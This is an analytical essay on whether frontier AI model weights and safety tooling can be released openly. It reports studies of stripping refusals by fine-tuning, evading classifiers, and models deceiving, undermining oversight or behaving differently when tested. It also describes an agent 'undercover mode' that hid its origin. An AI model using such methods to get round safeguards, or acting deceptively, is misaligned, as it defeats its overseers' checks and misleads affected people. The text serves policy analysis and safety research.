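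This is Anthropic's own account of its product, and the protection is incomplete. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during brief testing. But Anthropic was willing to release the model to the public only with the classifiers, so it evidently did not consider the trained refusals enough.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. To the extent that those safeguards were classifiers and account controls, the case for offering the models as a service does not apply to releasing their weights.

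So the claim holds for models with seriously dangerous abilities, at least as developers protect them now. It would be weaker if the developer had successfully filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because every copy of the model would then carry the main protection. Losing the service layers matters much less for a model that can do little harm.

### People who never become customers

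The main objection to relying on these safeguards is that they bind only a developer's own customers. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, argues that the power to revoke access is part of a contract and has no effect on anyone who uses another model. In his view, the people the safeguards are supposed to stop "were never customers". Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which had just signed an open letter supporting open models. He points out that about two million open models are already available on the website Hugging Face, many of them small enough to run on a laptop, and that most of the companies releasing the strongest ones are outside the US government's reach.

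Some Russian and Iranian operators disguised their location to use ChatGPT, and lost their accounts. They could have downloaded a model and used it without anyone watching, but presumably they found ChatGPT better or more convenient.

Krikorian is right that a banned user can go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware and asked it what they could automate with DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. The report also links one operation that OpenAI had disrupted to another on Anthropic's service. A ban therefore causes some delay and inconvenience and may expose the operation, but banned users can still get help with tasks that open-weight models already do well.

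The safeguards achieve more when the hosted model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks reflects this by giving a low score to one that unlocks only what weaker models already offer. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues, estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones in 2024, depending on the task, and the gap has since narrowed. Service safeguards on a new frontier model may therefore keep its most dangerous abilities out of general reach for some months, giving others time to fix vulnerable software or prepare in other ways. They lose that time if the developer publishes the weights on the first day.

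## Can released weights stay protected without the developer's services?

A browser compiled from Chromium without Google's services is still sound, because the sandbox comes with the code. Its users lose conveniences such as synchronised bookmarks. But a model without its developer's service keeps all its capabilities and loses most of its safeguards, which run on the developer's servers. Anyone who holds a copy can try to remove the safeguards that remain.

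### How weights differ from source code

Reviewers can usually read a change to Chromium's code and tell what its author intended. But they have to run a model to learn what it does, and they tend to find only the behaviour they think to test for. Developers also can't remove a harmful ability from a model by deleting a particular line.

A developer also cannot take back released weights, though it can release a closed model's weights later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, because existing copies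 would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing the model.

Copies of Chromium can't be recalled either, but people who run an outdated browser mostly endanger themselves, so they have a reason to accept Chrome's updates. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who wants to exploit a model's flaw has an incentive to refuse the corrected version. The paper gives this as one reason not to expect the benefits of open-source software to carry over to the most capable models. Another is that model flaws take a lot of time and money to study and often have no straightforward fix.

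Finally, anyone with the weights can continue training them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skill required is a weak barrier, because a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for people with no training to download. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so it was not written by opponents of open release.

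### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Researchers showed in 2023 that they could remove a model's refusals cheaply, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). One team undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing, and another needed about 100 training examples. Researchers also removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service, but the developer can detect such attempts and close the account.

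Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the released model reveals little about the versions other people make from it. That seems right for refusals but is less clearly true of abilities, because a developer can estimate before release how much ability further training would add.

Since 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. In their own tests, they often reported resistance to thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best of these defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them.

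Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *TamperBench*. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight models, five of which had a published defence built in, and searched for the settings that did the most damage in each combination. They scored harm from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost the relevant knowledge is not very dangerous.

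Every model failed under attack. The worst result for each was above 0.74, and for the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective built-in defence lowered the worst result by 0.12. But few people would choose to use that model, because it scored only about 0.18 on the general test even before it was attacked, compared with 0.45 for the undefended original.

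Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none of the 21 resulting versions resisted the full set of attacks while staying useful. Two defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After tuning, one cut a model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, harm scores were at least 0.82 with either defence. Such methods may therefore help against careless fine-tuning or a few bad examples in a company's own data, but they do not stop someone who is trying to remove the refusals.

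Most of the models in the study were small. The defences of the two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, failed about as easily in a shorter test. The study covered only defences that teach a model to refuse, so it does not show what happens when a model never learned the dangerous knowledge.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Even if a model's refusals will not last after release, its developer can test beforehand what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build one as good from scratch. The researchers simulated such an attack by training the larger gpt-oss model further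 with OpenAI's own methods.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. Next, they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking.

They compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 overall and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

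Testing the released version of a model can greatly understate what it can do after retraining. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human experts' baseline. It remained well below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a skill that may matter more to someone trying to carry out the work.

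The hacking results were less worrying. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The extra training also made no clear difference. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models, but did not advance them substantially. They did not give the rival open models the same extra training, which made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. But their training data were limited and their tools simple, so they may have underestimated what a better-prepared attacker could get out of the model.

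The study had just shown that the model's safeguards would not survive, but OpenAI released it because it was too weak to do very much harm by the standards of mid-2025. OpenAI was already treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, so the same test of a stronger model could well have led OpenAI not to release it. Other developers may not know how their models would have done. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release.

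### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering training data is the most promising way to make a safeguard last, because further training cannot simply uncover knowledge the model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed in how much text about dangerous biology the researchers had removed.

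The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of terms common in research on dangerous pathogens, and let through any document with fewer than two of them. That cleared more than 90% of the documents with almost no computing. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term list had caught, about 8% of the main training set.

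The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid the protection from one of those methods, had no effect on them.

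This is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps are not expensive. The attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is

$$34 \times \$3 \approx \$100.$$

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they expect the training material to be harder to obtain. The set of harmless substitute documents and questions they used cost its creators more than $200,000, and dangerous material would take rarer expertise to assemble. They did not test how much of it an attacker would need.

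Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given each question with the summary that contained the answer. A second defence, circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes text on a forbidden subject, stopped them from doing so. But combining fine-tuning with the supplied text defeated every defence the researchers had, whether the defences were used alone or together.

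How much this gap matters is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. Still, an expert searches the literature much better than a novice, and a model that knows the subject may have the same advantage over one that does not. Models now routinely search the web as part of a task, which makes the gap more serious than if they worked only from memory.

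Filtering seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss's ability in biology. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. One plausible reason is that a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all such documents, but they were training much smaller models that were not competitive with others of their size. It is still unclear whether a developer could filter a frontier model's training data as thoroughly without making the model worse at medicine.

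Filtering the training data works best on specialised scientific knowledge, which comes from a small and recognisable part of that data. It does not reliably prevent abusive language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking is harder still to address, because programmers use the same knowledge to find and fix flaws. A developer that filtered out that knowledge would have a much worse coding model to sell.

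*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses the next step in such an attack. It proposes a defence meant to stop a released model from acquiring a chosen ability through later training, while leaving it useful for other work. If a defence like this held up under independent attack, it would complement filtering, which removes knowledge but does not prevent anyone from putting it back.

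### Keeping part of the model closed

A developer could also publish most of a model and withhold the dangerous part, much as Google publishes Chromium but keeps some of Chrome's components closed. Tse and colleagues describe early research that tries to do this by training selected abilities into separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the release. The developer could then sell access to the complete model. This would be the closest equivalent in weights to the Chromium and Chrome split, but researchers have so far demonstrated the technique only at small scale.

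A developer could also keep a few of the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, on its own servers and let users run the rest themselves. The developer could still refuse service. But the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing portion. Casper and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know how much of a big model a developer would have to withhold to prevent reconstruction.

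Encrypting the weights, or tying them to approved hardware, would give the developer similar control. Current methods for computing on encrypted data can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and large models have thousands of times more. Casper and colleagues do not count such arrangements as open-weight releases, because nobody outside the developer can run the full model independently, but they regard them as possible intermediate steps before a full release.

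### The dispute over open weights

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". He argues that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer revoke access, update the guardrails or prevent misuse. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that OpenAI was also warning US policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's position is less clear-cut because it has released an open-weight model itself. A spokesperson described open source as part of "democratizing access" but wanted it to fit within a national framework. The company had not explained how that would work.

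Both companies would benefit from rules that held back open competitors. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say this could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to protect themselves. Companies on the other side have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and on 24 July its chief executive promoted an open letter against excessive restrictions on these models, signed by 35 companies including Microsoft and Palantir.

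The critics do not seriously dispute Amodei's technical point, but they disagree with him about what follows from it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in favour of open release, accepts that people can remove a model's refusals, "sometimes with trivial ease", and that a released model may be impossible to withdraw.

Krikorian replies that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, while everyone else can use comparable open models. By the end of July 2026, these included a 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi model from Moonshot. This argument is strong for any ability that open models already have, but weak otherwise.

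Another reply is that if open models always stay behind the frontier, businesses and public agencies will have to rent the best AI from a few companies and will be unable to inspect or adapt it. The AI Frontiers essay calls this "digital feudalism". Researchers would also be worse off. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". The studies of tampering and filtering support that concern, since outsiders could not have done most of this work through a hosted service.

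The essay proposes that governments permit open models by default, and restrict them only when there is strong evidence of a serious risk that measures with fewer drawbacks cannot reduce. That rule is reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer can change or withdraw the model when such evidence appears. With published weights, evidence from misuse comes too late to affect the decision to release them. The essay partly addresses this problem by accepting that governments might require independent tests before release. Its claim that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages was more defensible in August 2025 than it is now.

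Delaying release also keeps everyone dependent on the developer, a drawback that supporters of closed models tend to understate. A company can safely publish last year's model every year, so that each model eventually becomes open, and people will still always depend on the company for the current one.

### How much harm does one release add?

Much of this dispute is about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. A dangerous-sounding answer adds little risk if a search engine or an older model gives the same one.

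For a simple estimate, compare publishing a model's weights with offering it only as a hosted service. Let $h_{\text{open}}$ and $h_{\text{hosted}}$ be the monthly harm in each case, and let $L$ be the number of months before someone else publishes an equally capable model. The added harm is roughly

$$\Delta H = (h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{hosted}}) \times L.$$

Suppose, for illustration, published weights would lead to ten serious incidents a month and the hosted service would lead to two. If the model is eight months ahead of every open rival, publishing it right away would add $(10-2)\times 8 = 64$ incidents. If it is one month ahead, publishing would add eight, and if an equally capable open model is already available, it would add none.

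The estimate is incomplete, because the first release may help competitors catch up and some harms are too severe to treat as a monthly average. But it shows why the same policy can be reckless for one model and harmless for another. It also shows why waiting helps, since each month the weights stay closed shortens $L$ by a month and gives the developer more evidence from its own service.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages like these in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then offered it to more people as a service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

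The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI recommends different checks depending on how a model compares with the best closed ones.

| The released model | What people could already use | Likely added harm | Checks that Tse and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the best closed models | Nothing as capable | Potentially large | The most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring |
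| About equal to them | The same abilities, behind a developer's safeguards | Depends on how much those safeguards prevent | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well behind them | Usually similar open models | Usually small | Simpler tests and self-governance |

The middle row looks too lenient. If one model comes with classifiers and account checks, publishing an equally capable model without them still gives attackers something new. Tse and colleagues make nearly the same point elsewhere in the framework, arguing that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

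Marginal risk can also be misleading when developers assess it one release at a time. In the example, eight successive releases, each one month ahead of the last, would add eight incidents apiece, or 64 in total, as many as the single frontier release. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model changed very little. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and recommended also considering absolute risk, the total harm a model could do regardless of what else is available. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would stop such a series at some point, but comparing each model only with the previous one might never stop it.

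### Old attacks with cheap models

Attackers are already using open models. On 24 November 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks using AI. The agency attributed this largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The software consists of agent programs that developers had built for authorised security testing.

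The NCSC found nothing novel in the attacks, which exploited known weaknesses with tools that gave the agents no ability a typical attacker lacked. Only the speed, scale, persistence and cost had changed. Three weeks earlier the agency's head, Richard Horne, had predicted much the same, saying that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities at a once unimaginable scale (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

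The NCSC report offers some support to both sides of the dispute. It mentions illegal resellers, which shows that attackers also get around the controls on hosted models. It groups these resellers with open weights, so it does not establish how much of the rise came from open weights. Organisations that keep their software up to date are also less exposed to attacks on known weaknesses. However, a provider can close a reseller's account after discovering it, while nobody can cut off access to a downloaded model.

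The report also exposes a weakness in how developers usually judge marginal risk. They mostly ask whether a model can do something that earlier models could not. An open model used in these attacks might have passed that test and still made attacks easy enough for many more people to attempt. A better test would also measure how much easier a model makes it to cause harm that is already possible.

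On 1 December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking ability, although the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find. Sixteen months earlier, no model in the gpt-oss study could get through a much easier network without hints. A developer that published weights with this level of ability could not rely on refusals to protect them, and filtering out the knowledge behind that ability would also remove much of what makes the model useful to programmers.

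## Could a developer publish its safety code and keep the rest closed?

A developer that considers its weights too dangerous to publish can still publish much of what it uses to make the model safe. This would reverse the Chromium arrangement, since the developer would keep the core closed and open some of the protective parts. Outsiders could then examine the safety work without getting the model.

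"Safety code" can mean four kinds of material: tools for testing a model, classifiers and the policies they apply, written instructions about how the model should behave, and the code and data for safety training. Examples of all four are already public. Publishing tests or instructions gives attackers little help. Publishing a classifier is much riskier because attackers can practise evading it.

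### Evaluation tools

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a toolkit for testing AI models, in May 2024. Researchers use it to set up multi-step tasks, run them on different models, score the results and keep detailed logs. The UK government quoted the institute's chair as saying that successful collaboration on testing needed "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations".

Other organisations have adopted Inspect. According to AISI, more than 240 people have contributed to the main toolkit, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR, another evaluation group, built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. This resembles Microsoft's move to Chromium,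 except that none of these organisations sells a frontier model.

AISI has opened only "parts of the research stack" behind its tests. It has since added a playbook on the rest of the work, such as isolating untrusted code and hosting very large models, with links to any public code. The ready-made tests cover open benchmarks, so collecting them revealed few secrets.

Anthropic's Petri tests how a model behaves instead of how capable it is. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation. An "auditor" model then acts out the situation with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for misconduct. In the first release, in October 2025, Anthropic applied 111 seeds to 14 frontier models and found deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it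 a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Outsiders can therefore test Claude in much the same way as Anthropic does.

In 2026 Anthropic handed development of its testing tool, Petri, to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founders include the creator of Inspect, so that other companies would see the results as neutral. Anthropic's products do not run on Petri, which makes it easier to give away than a browser engine such as Chromium's.

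The developer keeps some of its advantage in testing. Models can often detect that a situation is artificial, and may behave differently when they do. A newer add-on to Petri makes tests more realistic by using a product's real system prompt and the real agent software around the model. Anthropic has these for all its products, but an outsider may not have either.

### Classifiers and their policies

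OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model takes a written policy and the content to be checked, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. A traditional classifier is instead trained on thousands of labelled examples, without the rules behind the labels. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator of a gaming forum could supply the forum's rules on cheating and change them the next day without retraining the model.

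OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the model as an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, a tool the company uses on its own products. OpenAI kept Safety Reasoner closed, and users of the open model have to supply their own policies. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of policies they could use to protect teenagers, written as prompts for the model (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

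The chat company Discord and the non-profit ROOST, which develops open safety tools, were among the early testers. ROOST's chief technology officer found the model good at understanding different policies and explaining its reasoning, though ROOST was also OpenAI's partner in the release.

A small company may struggle to afford to run OpenAI's safety model at scale. OpenAI warns that the model takes a lot of time and computing, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. Like Anthropic, it reduces the computing needed by screening content with small classifiers first. A downstream project would have to build its own screening system.

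In November 2026 OpenAI took a middle course between open and closed release for a classifier that detects previously unknown images of child sexual abuse. The classifier, announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, is free, but only for organisations that OpenAI approves. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), these organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to the US clearing house for such cases. OpenAI also published the classifier's test results.

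*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) welcomed those results because platforms had been relying on a handful of classifiers whose makers disclosed very little about them. A platform that knows how often a classifier errs can decide how many people it needs to check the flagged images. Abusers learn much less from an error rate than from a copy of the classifier.

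### System prompts and behaviour specifications

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, left Grok's system prompt open for users to read. In February 2025, users noticed a new instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owns xAI. According to Fortune (2025), a co-founder said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it after users complained. Outside checking worked here within days, and it required no technical skill.

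In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, which xAI again blamed on an unauthorised change. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so the public could comment on every change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Two months later Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI attributed them partly to a line in the system prompt. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was copying the prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended automating this. By about May 2026 nobody had updated the GitHub collection for six months, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party listing.

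A developer gives up little by publishing a system prompt, since people can often get a chatbot to repeat it anyway. But the prompt is only one influence on the model's behaviour, and xAI's collection of prompts does not include the model itself.

A behaviour specification sets out how a developer wants its models to act. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are both public. These documents help outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is a fault or something the developer chose. If a model refuses to discuss a medicine, a reader can look up whether the developer intended that, and complain about either the rule or the model's failure to follow it.

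### Safety-training code and data

Closed developers are more reluctant to publish their safety training data. The data contain harmful requests paired with the answers the developer wants, so they amount to a detailed list of what the model should refuse. An attacker could look for subjects the list leaves out, and a competitor could train its own model on the data.

The fullest releases come from developers that also publish their weights. Ai2 released everything for Olmo 3, including the data and code for its later training. Outsiders have used such models to repeat a closed company's safety research. For example, one of the British government's public code collections includes a reproduction of an Anthropic experiment on how a model that learns to cheat at its training tasks can start to misbehave more widely. The reproduction uses Olmo and gpt-oss models and includes the training tasks,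 settings and test scripts.

### What publication helps and harms

Smaller developers gain the most from reusing safety material because they rarely have the staff to produce their own. Larger developers gain credibility and free testing. Everyone gains from common standards. If two companies test their models with the same tool and settings, a customer or regulator can compare the results, which isn't possible when each company designs its own test and reports only the score.

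Concern about helping competitors seems a weak reason to keep testing tools secret, because companies do not sell these tools and a rival that tests its models better makes the industry safer. It is a stronger reason to keep safety-training data secret, because those data also make a model more pleasant and reliable to use.

A more serious problem is that published tests can leak into training data. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of all situations of some kind. Its developer publishes a test covering a sample of them, and a later version learns, by accident or design, to behave perfectly in half of the published situations. If nothing else changes, the test will now report

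$$0.5 \times 0\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 10\%$$

although the model still misbehaves in about 20% of the situations that are not in the test. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing the tool and keeping some scenarios private. Petri also has some protection built in, because its auditor model improvises each conversation. Its seeds are public, however, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios as well as measures to make tests harder for models to recognise.

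| Material | Main benefit of publishing it | Main risk | A reasonable way to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tools | Comparable tests that anyone can repeat | Models learn the test | Publish the tool and some scenarios, and keep others private |
| Classifiers | Protection for smaller services | Attackers practise on a copy | Publish general-purpose ones; limit access to those guarding the most dangerous subjects |
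| Prompts and specifications | The public can see and dispute the rules | Small | Publish every version automatically |
| Safety-training code and data | Researchers can repeat and improve the method | A list of what the training covers, and help to rivals | Publish the code and a sample of harmless data |

### Why a classifier is not like a cipher

Security engineers have a well-known argument against secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system except the key. Modern cryptographers follow this principle by publishing their designs, letting experts attack them for years, and keeping only the keys secret.

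It works because a key is a random number with an enormous range of possible values. With a 128-bit key there are $2^{128}$ possibilities, and an attacker has to try half of them on average. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take

$$\frac{2^{127}}{10^{12}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{26} \text{ seconds},$$

or about five billion billion years. Knowing the design does not shorten this if the design is sound. If a key leaks, its owner picks another and keeps the same design.

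A classifier has no key. Its weights determine which requests it lets through, so anyone with a copy also has all its mistakes and only needs to find one. Suppose it misses one harmful attempt in 10,000, and that each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n.$$

If each attempt to get past a safety classifier independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 30,000 attempts. With a private copy of the classifier, an attacker making ten attempts a second would need 50 minutes. On a hosted service that closed the account after 100 attempts, the chance would be about 1%. Retraining the classifier would fix the mistake the attacker found but probably leave others, whereas replacing a cryptographic key makes the old one useless.

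With gpt-oss-safeguard, the written policy works a little like a key, since an operator can keep it private and change it quickly. But it is a poor key, because an attacker could guess most of it. Most sites forbid similar things and publish their rules for users.

Kerckhoffs's principle is still a useful warning to AI developers to plan for their designs leaking. A leaked classifier design is much less of a problem if the service also limits attempts and monitors for repeated failures.

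### Signal and Twitter

The messaging app Signal makes the same distinction. It publishes the code of its apps and servers, and its encryption is secure even if everyone knows how it works. But in November 2021 it announced that it would keep one new server component, a spam detection system, private. *Improving first impressions on Signal* (jimio, 2021) says that spammers would read the code and adjust their tactics, and calls transparency "a major disadvantage" in this work.

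Signal limited the exception by publishing the interfaces between the spam filter and the rest of the server, and it promised to keep as little code private as possible. A copy of Signal's server code from June 2025 still has the filter as a separate module. The secrecy also does not weaken Signal's main promise, because messages are encrypted on users' phones and the server cannot read them whatever code it runs.

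An AI developer could copy this structure, but the closed part would matter more to its customers than Chrome's does to Chrome users. An AI classifier screens what people write and determines whether they get an answer. If it wrongly blocks a chemist's work, the chemist cannot inspect it to see why. Developers could partly make up for this by publishing the policy and the classifier's error rates, and by letting people appeal.

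Twitter withheld much more when it published its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. It left out code that might help "bad actors", including anything that could undermine its work against child sexual exploitation. It also withheld the training data, the model weights and the code for recommending advertisements.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined Twitter's release for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter had omitted even the training code for most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts. He considered this a significant gap because platforms increasingly use these classifiers to choose borderline posts to show to fewer people, without telling anyone. He did not think the risk of people gaming a system was in principle an argument against transparency, since platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it.

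Outsiders also could not use Twitter's code to find out why a particular post spread, because they had neither the models nor the data. The most informative thing Twitter published was its formula for weighing likes, replies and other reactions, which was not in the code. The equivalent for an AI developer would be publishing the program that runs a classifier without its policy, weights or test results, which would look open but let outsiders check very little.

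The company, by then called X, published a new version in January 2026 but this time withheld those weightings "for security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University calls the code "redacted" and useless for auditing.

X has since become much more open. In May 2026 it added a small trained model for ranking posts and a set of classifiers for spam and rule-breaking. In August it published a code base 10 to 15 times larger, including systems that filter out rule-breaking posts, some of which outsiders can run. If spam on X does not get noticeably worse over the next year or so, Signal's caution will look less necessary, at least for systems whose owners update them often.

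### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, at the end of March 2026. It normally distributes the program in a compressed form that is hard to read, but version 2.1.88 also included a 59.8-megabyte debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the original source, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, according to TechSpot (2026). An intern at another company noticed the file and published the code. *Inside Claude Code*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that people made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub before Anthropic withdrew the package.

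The leak did not include the model's weights. According to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic said the leak also exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and blamed human error in packaging the release. The leak left Anthropic with public code and a closed model, roughly the arrangement that OpenAI and Google chose for their own coding agents.

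Readers learned that each of the agent's more than 40 tools has its own permission check between the model and the user's computer, and that the agent treats its memory as a hint to verify before acting. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, calls the agent's three-layer permission system the most elegant of the group. The system refuses any action by a background agent that would need a person's approval. The study presumably relied on leaked code, since Anthropic had not published any. Other developers can now copy the design.

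They also found things that Anthropic had not announced. According to notes in the code, a test version of an unreleased model made false claims nearly 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. An "undercover mode" instructed the agent not to reveal that it came from Anthropic when contributing to public software projects. The maintainers of those projects had an interest in knowing this, and probably would not have learned it from code that Anthropic had prepared for publication.

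The harms in these reports were mostly predictions. Nolan expected competitors to study the design and improve their own products, and a security researcher warned that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help skilled attackers get around its safeguards. The leak did expose unfinished features to rivals. The most immediate danger to users that week came from a separate attack, in which criminals put malware into Axios, a popular programming library that some Claude Code installations could have downloaded.

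The permission checks mainly protect users from their own agent's mistakes, so most people have no reason to defeat them. An attacker who plants malicious instructions in a file for the agent to read would benefit from knowing how the checks work, but Codex CLI and Gemini CLI face the same risk, and their code has been public all along. One leak is not enough evidence that publication is safe, but it suggests that Anthropic was protecting its product plans more than its users by keeping this code closed.

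xAI published its own coding agent, Grok Build, deliberately. In July 2026 users discovered that it could upload the entire folder they were working in to the company's servers, and one reported losing control of passwords and private documents this way. xAI disabled the feature and released all the code within about a day, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. Users had found the fault without the source code, but with it they could have found the fault before running the program.

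### Small open versions of closed models

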